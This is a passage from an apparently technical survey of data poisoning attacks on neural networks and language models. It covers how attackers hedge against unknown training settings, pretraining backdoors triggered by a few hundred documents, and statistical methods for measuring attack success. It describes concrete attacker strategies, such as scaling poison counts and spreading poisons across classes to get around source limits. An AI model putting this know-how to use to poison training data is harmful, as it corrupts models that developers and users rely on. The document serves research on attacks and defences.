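Many victims stop training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, but that accuracy doesn't show whether a targeted attack is working. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this rule would have ended training after about 50 epochs with or without poisons. Stopping in the first few epochs wouldn't obviously help either, since in Geiping and colleagues' plot even the clean network's early steps moved it toward the attacker's label on average.

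Backdoors can survive early stopping too. Truong and colleagues included it in their standard training procedure, and their backdoors still worked.

Early stopping is more promising against an availability poison that the network learns late. Accuracy on clean validation images would rise while the network learns real features and fall once it relies on the added pattern instead, so the victim could save the model at peak accuracy. If the network relied on the pattern from the first epochs, there would be no good earlier model to save. An attacker who expects early stopping therefore has another reason to make the poison easy to learn.

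Language-model developers usually go through most of their pretraining data only once, so a model whose training stops early is also trained on fewer poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. If an attacker spreads 250 such documents evenly through the data and the developer stops halfway, the model is trained on only about 125 of them, and the backdoor might well fail. With 500 documents, it would still be trained on about 250.

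## How an attacker can hedge against unknown training settings

An attacker who worries that a developer will stop training halfway can publish 500 poisoned documents instead of 250. This is a simple case of *hedging*, which means making poisons that work across many possible training settings and seeds instead of one assumed case. In the general form, the attacker assigns a probability $P(h)$ to each combination of training settings $h$ that the victim might use, and looks for the poisons with the lowest average loss:

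$$\min_{X_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P,\; s}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta(X_p;\, h,\, s)\big)\Big]$$

Like the original two-level objective, this is intractable for deep networks. Retraining 24 surrogates for 200 epochs after each of 60 adjustments would take 288,000 epochs, and the attacker still wouldn't know which pixels to change. The published methods replace most of this training with something that takes less computation.

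### The average victim and the worst victim

An attacker can also prepare for the training settings that suit the poisons least:

$$\min_{X_p}\ \max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta(X_p;\, h,\, s)\big)\Big]$$

The average over seeds stays, because almost any attack fails for some seed and nobody picks seeds to thwart the attacker.

The two objectives can favour different poisons. In this invented example, an attacker compares three sets by their success rates under three possible settings, with the probability of each setting in brackets:

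| Poisons | Crops and flips, SGD (70%) | Crops and flips, Adam (20%) | Four-image mixup (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 5% | 73% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 75% | 10% | 79% | 10% |
| C | 65% | 60% | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

An attacker who assumes the most common settings picks A, one who averages over the settings picks B, and one who guards against the worst case picks C. C has the best average result only if the attacker considers mixup more than about 36% likely.

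If a single victim chooses settings without knowing about the poisons, the average is the attacker's chance of success, provided the probabilities are right. The worst case is more relevant to availability attacks, whose victims may try several settings. The attacker can also calculate it without assigning probabilities, but the list of settings still matters. If every poison fails under one of the listed settings, A, B and C all score zero, and the attacker can't use the worst case to choose between them.

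### Many surrogates at different stages

For MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues keep 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from about the first epoch to the 24th. They repeat the following steps 60 times:

1. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on the data with the current poisons.
2. Average the adversarial loss over the 24 copies.
3. Work out how each pixel of the poisons affects this average, change the pixels to lower it, and trim any change that exceeds the bounds.
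4. Train the original surrogates for one more epoch on clean data. If a surrogate has reached the last stage, give it new random weights and start it again.

If $\tilde\theta_m(X_p)$ stands for the weights of copy $m$ after its two steps, the objective is

$$\min_{X_p}\ \frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \tilde\theta_m(X_p)\big)$$

Crafting the poisons on models at different stages of training makes them useful whenever they appear in a batch, and restarting those models with new random weights keeps the poisons from depending on particular initial weights.

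Huang and colleagues tested both parts. Using many surrogates clearly helped, as described earlier, but the evidence for new random weights is weaker. When the surrogates kept their original initializations, the average success rate was 51% over 100 victim training runs, compared with 60% for the full method. Huang and colleagues call this improvement modest but significant. Even if each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

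Looking more than two steps ahead made little difference. Looking one step ahead gave worse poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. Huang and colleagues argue that looking only a few steps ahead also keeps the poisons from fitting one initialization too closely.

All 24 surrogates use the same training settings, so $P$ in the hedged objective puts all its weight on one combination of settings, and the method averages only over seeds and stages. The poisons' robustness to new learning rates, batch sizes and augmentation, described earlier, therefore seems to be a side effect of averaging over many seeds.

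An attacker can't judge from the surrogates when the poisons are finished. In a test with 10% of the data poisoned, the average surrogate loss levelled off after about 25 adjustments, but the poisons kept getting more effective against fully trained victims up to adjustment 200. To measure how well the hedge works, the attacker has to train some test victims.

### Restarts and mixed ensembles

Gradient matching needs only one trained surrogate, so the attacker has time for other precautions. Geiping and colleagues run the optimization eight times from random starting perturbations and keep the poisons whose gradient best matches the target's. These *restarts* raised the success rate. But the attacker uses the surrogate to choose which poisons to keep, so restarts protect against an unlucky optimization run and only indirectly against a victim with unknown training settings.

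The attacker can also match gradients on an ensemble of surrogates. Geiping and colleagues tried this on the from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a bound of 8/255. Each figure for a single architecture is the share of 100 trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
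| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.7% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.0% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.7% |

(The benchmark itself lists 25% for one surrogate against MobileNetV2, which is why its average for gradient matching was 26%.)

Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one made little difference beyond what chance could explain, and it didn't help against VGG11. Adding two VGG11 surrogates raised the success rate on VGG11 from 7% to 35%, which accounts for nearly all of the mixed ensemble's advantage. The mixed ensemble therefore helped mainly against an architecture it contained, and this test doesn't show how well it would work against a fourth architecture.

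Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent, their backdoor version of gradient matching, using surrogate ensembles with and without the victim's architecture. They measured success as the share of triggered test images from one class that the victim assigns to the attacker's class. An ensemble that included the victim's architecture reached 68% on ResNet-18, 67% on MobileNetV2 and 85% on VGG11. Ensembles without it reached 63%, 42% and 55%, which is only 5 points lower on ResNet-18 but 25 to 30 points lower on the other two. The ensembles also differed in size, six surrogates against four, so the missing architecture may not explain the whole drop.

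### Retraining the surrogate on the poisons

Basic gradient matching uses a surrogate trained on clean data, although the victim will train on poisoned data. MetaPoison has nearly the same mismatch, because the attacker trains copies of its surrogates on the poisons for at most two steps and then discards them. Souri and colleagues reduce this mismatch by pausing at evenly spaced points during the 250 optimization steps and retraining the surrogate for 40 epochs on the dataset with the current poisons. The attacker then continues optimizing the poisons with the retrained surrogate.

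The table shows what retraining and ensembles each contributed on CIFAR-10 when the victim and surrogates were ResNet-18s. Each success rate is averaged over triggered images and over runs with randomly drawn pairs of classes. The number of epochs is calculated at 40 per training or retraining.

| Surrogates | Retrainings | Surrogate training (epochs) | Success rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
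| 1 | 0 | 40 | 63.5% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 64.7% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 160 | 74.8% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 85.3% | 5.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 360 | 86.5% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 800 | 88.5% | 6.0 |

Retraining one surrogate four times raised the success rate by 22 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. Using four surrogates without retraining took a similar amount of computation and raised it by 11 points, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Beyond 200 epochs, more computation barely raised the success rate.

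The advantage of retraining may not carry over to other architectures. Poisons made with one retrained ResNet-18 reached 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11, while ensembles that used no retraining and also excluded the victim's architecture reached 42% and 55%. Against an unfamiliar architecture, knowing more precisely how one network responds to the poisons seems less useful to the attacker than making the poisons with several kinds of network.

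Souri and colleagues' experiments hide the victim's architecture from the attacker but keep most training settings the same, although they describe this as a setting where the attacker knows neither. Surrogates and victims both use SGD with momentum, batches of 128, the same weight decay, and crops and flips. The main difference is that the victims train for 80 epochs instead of 40. MobileNetV2 and VGG11 also start at a tenth of ResNet-18's learning rate, so the results for unfamiliar architectures may partly reflect the different learning rate.

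Success also varied widely between runs. With four retrainings, the attack succeeded on an average of 85% of triggered images, but most runs exceeded 95%, so some must have done far worse. Souri and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to the choice of classes, because some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even when the trigger is present.

### Poisons that survive small changes in the weights

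He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from the worst case instead of the average. They consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, with a training loss of at most $\tau$, and try to make the attack work on the one where it works least:

$$\min_{X_p}\ \max_{\theta:\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)\,\le\,\tau}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta)$$

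Nobody can search all of these models, so the paper searches only near the weights $\theta^*$ of one trained surrogate:

$$\min_{X_p}\ \max_{\|v\|\,\le\,\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta^* + v)$$

The shift $v$ can't be longer than $\rho$, which is 0.05 in the experiments. If $a$ is the adversarial gradient at $\theta^*$, the most harmful small shift is approximately

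$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}$$

because moving in the direction of the gradient raises the loss fastest. The attacker recalculates the adversarial gradient at $\theta^* + \hat v$ and makes poisons that match it.

This shift is far too small to cover the models that a new seed could produce. In the targeted version, the attacker calculates the shift once from a clean surrogate, so it doesn't depend on the poisons. The method is then ordinary gradient matching with an adversarial gradient from slightly different weights. The worst-case objective may explain why the method helps, but it doesn't guarantee anything about retrained victims. He et al. also acknowledge that their approximation doesn't explicitly account for other architectures.

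They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16/255 and trained victims in several ways. In the table, SAM is a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the training loss. Success rates are averages over repeated attacks with new targets and newly trained victims.

| Victim's training | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
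| SGD | 73.1% | 80.1% | 7.0 |
| Adam | 80.2% | 85.4% | 5.2 |
| Cutout | 82.4% | 90.3% | 7.9 |
| Mixup | 58.4% | 65.5% | 7.1 |
| SAM | 74.3% | 80.7% | 6.4 |

The sharpness-aware version did better every time, and by similar amounts, so it made the attack stronger but no less sensitive to the victim's settings. Switching from SGD to mixup lowered the success of ordinary gradient matching by 14.7 points and that of the sharpness-aware version by 14.6. The gains on other architectures were also similar, at 6.7 points on MobileNetV2 and 4.7 on VGG11.

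The method made availability poisons that altered every image somewhat less sensitive to the victim's training settings. Victims trained on ordinary error-minimizing poisons reached 21.2% accuracy with SGD and 28.9% with SAM, compared with 10.9% and 11.3% for the sharpness-aware version. Mixup still raised the victim's accuracy to 36.7%.

The SGD figures have reported standard errors of about 3.5 points, so a gain of 7 points is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The evidence is stronger at a bound of 8/255, where success rose from 35.4% to 48.4%. He and colleagues also found that both attacks succeeded less often when victims trained for 160 epochs instead of 40. Cutout raised the success of both attacks in these experiments, whereas Borgnia and colleagues had found that it lowered the success of gradient matching. Such conflicting results make it harder for an attacker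 to decide which settings to prepare for.

### What hedging costs

Geiping and colleagues estimate that making one set of MetaPoison poisons takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training. Each time the poisons are adjusted, each of the 24 surrogates makes three passes through the data, two to look ahead and one on clean images. Tracing the loss back to the pixels doubles this, so 60 adjustments take 8,640 epochs. They add 253 epochs to bring the surrogates to their starting stages, although the sum they write down for this comes to 276. Either way, the same computation could train 44 victims for 200 epochs each.

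Huang and colleagues describe MetaPoison as needing a similar amount of computation to feature collision, counting 5,760 passes through the network per poison for MetaPoison and 12,000 for feature collision. This comparison makes MetaPoison look more efficient than it is, because a feature collision pass involves only one image, while MetaPoison also has to process the clean images. Making 500 poisons with feature collision takes about as many image passes as 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. Still, MetaPoison took only about six hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10.

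Geiping and colleagues calculate that poisoning ImageNet for a ResNet-18 would take MetaPoison over 500 days on one of their graphics processors, while gradient matching takes less than four hours with a downloaded surrogate. Gradient matching is about 3,000 times faster because it gives up most of the hedge. They didn't use ensembles on ImageNet because of the compute required. Souri and colleagues, however, retrained an ImageNet surrogate twice, for 80 epochs each time, which raised the backdoor's success rate from 22% to 44%.

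The sharpness-aware shift adds very little computation. He et al. report that a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with one surrogate took about 157 seconds and had a success rate of 80.0%. An ensemble of eight surrogates raised the success rate to 87.1% but took ten times as long, or about 26 minutes. On a dataset this small, the extra time would deter few attackers.

### Simple patterns and larger budgets

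Some hedges don't require a surrogate model, which might not match the victim. BadNets doesn't need one because a network can learn to associate a coloured patch with a label from almost any starting weights. The autoregressive poisons in the previous section don't need one either, and their effect barely depended on the optimizer or schedule.

More recently, Souly and colleagues taught partly trained Pythia language models their language-switching backdoor at two learning rates, the low rate from the end of pretraining and the higher rate the model would normally have had at that stage. The backdoor reached a high success rate after roughly the same number of poisoned batches at both rates, though its progress was noisier at the higher one. Not knowing the learning rate may therefore be only a small handicap for an attacker who uses a simple trigger. However, each test had only three seeds,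 and every example in the poisoned batches was a poison, which a real attacker could hardly arrange. By contrast, halving the learning rate stopped all the attacks without triggers in *Localize-and-Detect*.

Simple patterns work better for backdoors and availability attacks than for targeted attacks, because poisons meant to change how a model labels one unaltered bird photograph have to relate to that photograph in some way.

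A targeted attacker can use a larger budget instead. More poisons push the average adversarial loss further below zero, which leaves a margin for unexpected settings. Suppose, for example, that losses vary over seeds with a standard deviation of 2 and that an unfamiliar optimizer raises them all by 3. If the average loss was −2, the success rate falls from 84% to 31%. If the average was −8, it falls from almost 100% to 99.4%. Anything that strengthens the attack widens this margin, so the sharpness-aware version can be a useful hedge even though it is just as sensitive as the original.

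Loosening the perturbation bound also gives the attacker a margin for error. In tests by Souri and colleagues, doubling the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the success rate from 37% to 85%, while doubling the number of poisons from 250 to 500 raised it from 72% to 85%. But looser bounds make the changes easier to see, and more poisons require more access to the data. Huang and colleagues advise victims not to let any single source supply a large share of a dataset or class. An attacker can partly get around such a limit by spreading poisons over all classes. When Souri and colleagues did so, their backdoor succeeded 42% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 67% with 3%.

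A victim may also use only part of the data that the attacker has poisoned. Geiping and colleagues simulated this on ImageNet by randomly removing half of the images, clean and poisoned alike, before training the victim. The attack succeeded in all five runs, and in three of five when they removed 70%. Random removal leaves the poisons' share of the data about the same, so the test mainly shows that the attack doesn't need the complete set of poisons. Huang and colleagues found that 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 made on their own, which supports the same conclusion.

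### Tests against Google Cloud AutoML

In the attacks described so far, the researchers chose the victim's training settings. Two tests from 2020 instead used Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained an image classifier on uploaded data without revealing the architecture or training settings.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images made using a network called ResNet20, and had the service train two models for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the 20 models, meaning at least four, classified their target bird as a dog. If exactly four did, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, and the range would be wider if success depended mostly on the bird. Poisons made on ResNet20 had succeeded over 70% of the time on other architectures that the researchers trained themselves, but with 1% of the data poisoned,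 so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded about 950,000 ImageNet images to the service, including poisons made using a ResNet-18, and had it train five models. They wanted the models to classify a photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. Only one did, but all five ranked Labrador retriever among the five most likely of 1,000 classes, so the poisons clearly had an effect.

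This attack also had advantages over the others. Its poisons made up 0.1% of the data, and their bound of 32/255 was twice the largest used in the paper's other ImageNet tests. When the attacker knew the architecture, an attack with half as many poisons and a bound of 8/255 succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18. The comparison is rough, because the service's models were all tested on the same otter image, whereas the 80% is an average over ten targets.

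Neither experiment shows how much of the loss came from the hidden settings and how much from the hidden architecture. Google may also have changed the service since 2020. Later tests haven't necessarily hidden more from the attacker. He and colleagues varied the victim's settings but chose them from a short list of well-known methods, and *SAGE* (2026) tests its data-cleaning defence against a gradient-matching attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure.

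### Does sensitivity protect the victim?

The benchmark collapses and the low success on AutoML suggest an argument that ordinary victims have little to fear:

1. An attack's success depends heavily on the victim's training settings and seed.
2. The attacker doesn't know these when making the poisons.
3. The attacker can't make poisons that work under most of the settings that victims are likely to use.
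4. An attack that succeeds only occasionally isn't worth attempting.

If all four are true, a victim who keeps the training settings private is reasonably safe without any other defence.

The claim about sensitivity holds most strongly for the older attacks on fine-tuned networks, several of which almost stopped working when the victim used augmentation. It holds less strongly for gradient matching, which still succeeded 58% of the time against the least favourable of the five training methods above.

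An attacker is unlikely to know the victim's random seed but can probably guess the training settings, since many victims use standard ones. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) gives an example from textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. A high learning rate improved results on clean pictures but made two kinds of poison more harmful, while a low rate could keep the model from learning both the poison and the concept. The researchers chose the default rate as the best compromise. Other users face the same trade-off, so an attacker who prepares for the default rate will often match the victim's setting.

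Some experiments give evidence against the claim that attackers can't prepare for most training settings. MetaPoison's poisons transferred to new learning rates and batch sizes, and gradient matching worked against VGG11 once the attacker used a mixed ensemble. But a defender could argue that these tests cover only a small part of the settings victims use. MetaPoison's surrogates all used the same settings, Sleeper Agent's victims mostly shared the surrogates' settings, and the mixed ensemble included the victim's architecture. The average success rate over real victims remains unknown because none of these experiments draws the victim's optimizer, learning rate, augmentation and training length at random from a realistic range.

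The AutoML results come closest to an estimate of the success rate, and they are low. But occasional success can be enough. If an attack works on 15% of victims and the outcomes are independent, as in the earlier example of a seed-dependent attack, the attacker has a 96% chance of compromising at least one of 20 victims. If success instead depends mostly on the target photograph, the attacker would do better to pick a more vulnerable one.

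An attacker can look for a vulnerable target without knowing the victim's settings. Xu and colleagues found that, before the attack, fine-tuned networks assigned the attacker's label an average confidence of 14% on targets where feature collision later succeeded, compared with 1% where it failed. The two groups overlap somewhat, but an attacker with several photographs to choose from could use this confidence to avoid the hardest targets.

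Splitting a poison budget among several targets can raise the expected number of successes but lower the chance of getting at least one, so it suits an attacker who wants as many errors as possible better than one who needs a single reliable error. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Geiping and colleagues succeeded on 90% of targets when they attacked one at a time but on only 36% when they attacked four together, because the four had to share the poisons. The expected number of successes rose from 0.9 to 1.45, but the chance of at least one success fell from 90% to about 83%, assuming the four outcomes are independent.

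The computation needed for an attack can also protect the victim. Huang and colleagues expected MetaPoison's computational demands to give researchers time to develop defences before such attacks became common. Gradient matching removed most of that obstacle later the same year. Hedging with many surrogates still takes a lot of computation on large datasets, but an attacker can get by with a downloaded surrogate, crops and flips, and a somewhat larger poison budget.

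Sensitivity to training settings therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success, but the attack can still be worth trying. A victim also cannot measure how much protection this sensitivity provides without knowing the poisons and the target.

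## How to measure and report variation across victim training runs

An attack's measured success rate depends on what the researcher repeats. Choosing a new target, making a new set of poisons, and retraining on the same files with a new seed each add a different kind of variation, and error bars can be far too small if the researcher treats them as interchangeable.

### Ten targets with eight retraining runs each

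Poisoning success varies between class pairs, targets and seeds, but testing every combination would take too much computation. Geiping and colleagues therefore draw ten cases at random for each experiment. Earlier papers concentrated on selected class pairs, such as birds and dogs, which can misrepresent the average. Each case has its own target class, poison class, target photograph and images to alter. For each case, they make one poisoned dataset and train eight newly initialized victims on it, or one victim in the ImageNet experiments.

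A run counts as a failure if the victim gives the target a wrong label other than the attacker's. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of the eight runs that succeed for target $t$, the reported rate and its standard error are

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat p_t,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is 10 and $s$ is the standard deviation of the ten shares. The eight runs make each share more precise but don't increase $n$.

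Geiping and colleagues also used one set of seeds to pick the CIFAR-10 cases for tuning the attack and another to pick the cases for the published results. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good variants of an attack, each with a standard error of 12 points, and keeps the one that scores highest. If the errors are independent, the winner will look about 18 points better than it is. Testing it again on new cases removes this bias. For the same reason, Geiping and colleagues encourage later researchers to draw new targets, ideally more than ten.

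### One hundred targets with one run each

In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, each of the 100 trials has a new target and a single victim, so each trial gives a yes or a no. They calculate the error with the binomial formula

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $N$ is the number of trials. If there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they replace $\hat p$ with one half, which gives the largest possible error. For 100 trials, that is 5 points.

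The formula requires independent trials, and the benchmark doesn't always have them. In one test, the researchers tried each set of poisons on two unfamiliar architectures and averaged the results. They list feature collision at 7.0% with an error of 1.80 points, which matches the formula only for $N=200$. But the 200 victims shared 100 sets of poisons, and attacks on two victims with the same poisons and target are likely to succeed or fail together. With $N=100$, the error would be 2.55 points. Other entries in the same column match $N=100$.

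### Why 80 runs can be worth only 15

The same mistake would matter much more with ten targets and eight runs each. When victims used crops and flips that the attacker hadn't planned for, gradient matching succeeded in 32.5% of runs, with a standard error of 12.27 points. Putting all 80 runs into the binomial formula would give only 5.2 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325\times 0.675}{80}}\approx 0.052$$

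The 80 runs give an error of 12.27 points in the estimated average success rate, about the same as 15 independent runs would give.

The reason is that runs on the same target resemble each other. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the true success probability between targets, and $V_w$ the average variance between runs on the same target. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. With $n$ targets and $m$ runs each,

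$$V_b+V_w=\bar p(1-\bar p),\qquad \mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_b+\frac{V_w}{m}\right)$$

Here the variances sum to 0.219, and multiplying the squared standard error by ten gives $V_b+V_w/8=0.151$. Solving the two equations gives $V_b\approx 0.141$ and $V_w\approx 0.079$, so roughly 64% of the variance lies between targets.

The two published figures nearly reveal the individual results. Each target had between zero and eight successes, and the ten counts must add up to 26 and reproduce the standard error. Only four combinations do so, if the standard deviation divides by ten (as most of the paper's other errors suggest) instead of the more usual nine:

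| Successes in eight runs, for targets with at least one | Targets with no success |
|---|---|
| 8, 8, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 | 5 |
| 8, 7, 5, 5, 1 | 5 |
| 7, 7, 7, 4, 1 | 5 |

In every combination, the attack never worked on four or five targets and worked at least seven times out of eight on two or three. Hardly any targets had a success rate near the average of 32.5%.

Ten targets give only a rough estimate of these quantities. Even for normally distributed data, a standard deviation from ten values can easily be off by a quarter. Dividing by nine instead of ten when calculating the variance would raise the standard error to 12.9 points and the share of variance between targets to about 67%. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 60%.

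### More targets or more runs?

With the variances above, the formula predicts the error for other ways of dividing 80 retraining runs. The last two columns estimate the total computation, with 40 epochs per victim. The totals for MetaPoison use Geiping and colleagues' estimate of 8,893 epochs per set of poisons. Those for gradient matching use an assumed 50 epochs per set. The attack's 250 steps on 500 images, repeated for eight restarts, process as many images as 20 epochs of training, but each step takes more computation than an ordinary training step.

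| Targets × runs | Standard error (points) | Gradient matching (epochs) | MetaPoison (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 8 | 12.3 | 3,700 | 92,000 |
| 20 × 4 | 9.0 | 4,200 | 181,000 |
| 40 × 2 | 6.7 | 5,200 | 359,000 |
| 80 × 1 | 5.2 | 7,200 | 715,000 |

For gradient matching, moving from 10 targets to 40 nearly halves the error for about 40% more computation. For MetaPoison, it almost quadruples the computation. If one set of poisons takes $C$ epochs to make and one victim takes $R$ epochs to train, the number of runs per target that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

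$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{C}{R}\cdot\frac{V_w}{V_b}}$$

This comes to about 1 for gradient matching and 11 for MetaPoison, assuming MetaPoison's variance divides in the same way. If the goal is an average over targets, eight runs per target is therefore sensible for an attack that takes a lot of compute but wasteful for one that takes little. With the 3,700 epochs of the 10 × 8 design, a researcher could test gradient matching on 41 targets with one run each and get an error of 7.3 points.

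### When the seed itself is the question

An experiment with only one run per target can't measure seed sensitivity because it can't distinguish the target-dependent attack described earlier from the seed-dependent one.

Two runs per target are enough to estimate the average effect of the seed. The two runs should give different results for a share $2V_w$ of the targets, which is about 16% with the variances above, or about six targets in a 40 × 2 design.

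Estimating the success probability for one particular target takes many more runs. With eight runs, the standard error at a true rate of 50% is 18 points, and even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 100 runs. Huang and colleagues' 72 networks per poison budget therefore provide a lot of information about their one bird, but little about other birds.

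For a backdoor, the equivalent mistake is to treat every triggered input as an independent trial. With 22 poisoned examples, Lelle measured an average success rate of 68.9% over three language-model adapters, each tested on 60 prompts. Counting these as 180 independent trials gives a standard error of 3.5 points, while calculating it from the spread between the three adapters gives 12.5 points. More test prompts would make each adapter's rate more precise but would barely reduce the larger error.

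Measured success can also depend on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues tracked one backdoor attack on a dataset of vehicles and saw its success rate fall from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs, then return to 100% two epochs later. Testing only the final model could have given either result. Evaluating the model at several late epochs takes no extra training, but the epochs of one run share a seed and don't count as separate runs.

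### No successes, or nothing but successes

An error bar understates uncertainty when every trial has the same outcome. Geiping and colleagues report 100% success with a standard error of 0.00 for victims that don't augment their data. The standard error is zero because all ten targets had the same average success rate, but other targets could still resist the attack. If more than 26% of targets were resistant, the attack would succeed on all of ten randomly chosen targets less than 5% of the time. So 26% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of resistant targets.

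Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid a zero error by substituting one half, but this goes too far in the other direction. They list feature collision on ResNet-18 as 0.0% with an error of 5.00 points. For zero successes in $N$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound $u$ solves

$$(1-u)^N=0.05,\qquad u\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

This gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 3% for 100 trials and about 11% for the 25 from-scratch trials on Tiny-ImageNet. The substitution also makes the error jump as the success rate changes. Three successes in 100 trials give an error of 5.00 points, while eight give 2.71.

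The 3% bound is valid only if the 100 trials are independent. If they came from ten targets with ten runs each, and the seed hardly mattered, they would count as closer to ten independent trials, and the bound would be closer to 26%.

### Comparing two attacks on the same targets

Both groups of researchers reuse the same random cases for every attack. Some targets are easy for most attacks, so a lucky draw of targets raises all the scores and partly cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from another. The correct error for a comparison comes from the differences on individual targets. If $d_t$ is the difference in success rate on target $t$,

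$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences. Suppose two attacks each have a standard error of 12 points, and their results have a correlation of 0.8 across targets. Treating them as unrelated gives an error of 17 points for the difference, while pairing gives 7.6.

Pairing can help much less when one attack almost always works. Planning for crops and flips raised gradient matching's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25% on the same ten targets. Treating the two results as unrelated gives an error of 13.7 points for the gain. The published figures imply that the stronger attack failed in only seven runs, five on one target and two on another. The paired error is between about 11.5 and 17.5 points, depending on which targets these were, and the gain is convincing throughout that range.

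Using the same seeds for the victims is less likely to help than using the same targets, because even if two victims start with identical weights, training on different poisons soon makes their weights diverge.

### One benchmark, two results

Schwarzschild and colleagues report a 25% success rate for gradient matching on MobileNetV2, while Geiping and colleagues report 36% on the same benchmark. Both papers used 100 trials and a single ResNet-18 surrogate, and they report the same results on the other two architectures, with 45% on ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11.

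If the two sets of trials were independent, the 11-point gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could produce. But the benchmark fixes the targets in advance, so the papers presumably attacked the same 100 photographs, and judging the gap requires the results for each target. If Geiping and colleagues succeeded on all 25 targets where Schwarzschild and colleagues did, plus 11 more, the gap is 3.3 standard errors and probably reflects a real difference in the setup. If Geiping and colleagues alone succeeded on 30 targets and Schwarzschild and colleagues alone succeeded on 19, the gap is 1.6 standard errors and may come from the seeds.

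Because the results on the other two architectures match exactly, it is unlikely that each paper reports its own complete set of runs. Two independent sets would match on both architectures less than 2% of the time, even with the same success probabilities. Perhaps the papers share those results and someone reran only MobileNetV2, possibly with different training settings. The benchmark trains from scratch for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, whereas Geiping and colleagues train MobileNetV2 for 40 epochs with 0.01 in their other experiments. A list of which targets succeeded, with the settings for each architecture, would probably have settled the question.

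### Victims trained on clean data

Some targets receive the attacker's label without any poison. If clean networks classify a blurry bird as a dog in 20% of runs, even a weak attack aiming for "dog" will appear to succeed in some runs. To account for this, researchers can train victims on the clean dataset with the same settings and count how often they give each target the attacker's label. For a targeted attack, this takes little computation because one clean network can classify every target in the study. Eight clean victims could therefore check ten targets or a thousand, but the estimate for each target would still rest on eight runs.

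*Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned language models, compares 32 poisoned training runs with 32 matched clean ones. The attack's average success rate was 51% in the poisoned runs and 0.25% in the clean ones, which leaves little doubt that the poison works on average. The researchers didn't train each combination of model and subject five times because the experiments had already cost several thousand dollars. Their variances therefore describe the spread between different models and subjects, so we can't tell from them whether retraining the same model on the same poisoned data would give the same result.

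Clean controls matter even more for testing a detector of poisoned models. Lelle set the detector's thresholds so that none of four clean adapters triggered a false alarm. By the formula for zero successes, even four independent trials with no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%. Lelle's result is weaker evidence than that because Lelle chose the thresholds to fit these four adapters. Lelle acknowledges that four is a small number.

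Results from a second detector, which examines the weights without running the model, show why clean controls need several seeds. The detector separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but did only modestly better than chance on one with 7 billion. On the larger model, the seed for the initial weights affected the detector's measurements more than the number of poisons did. A researcher with only one clean adapter could easily have mistaken the effect of a different seed for a sign of poisoning.

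### Variation over settings has no error bar of its own

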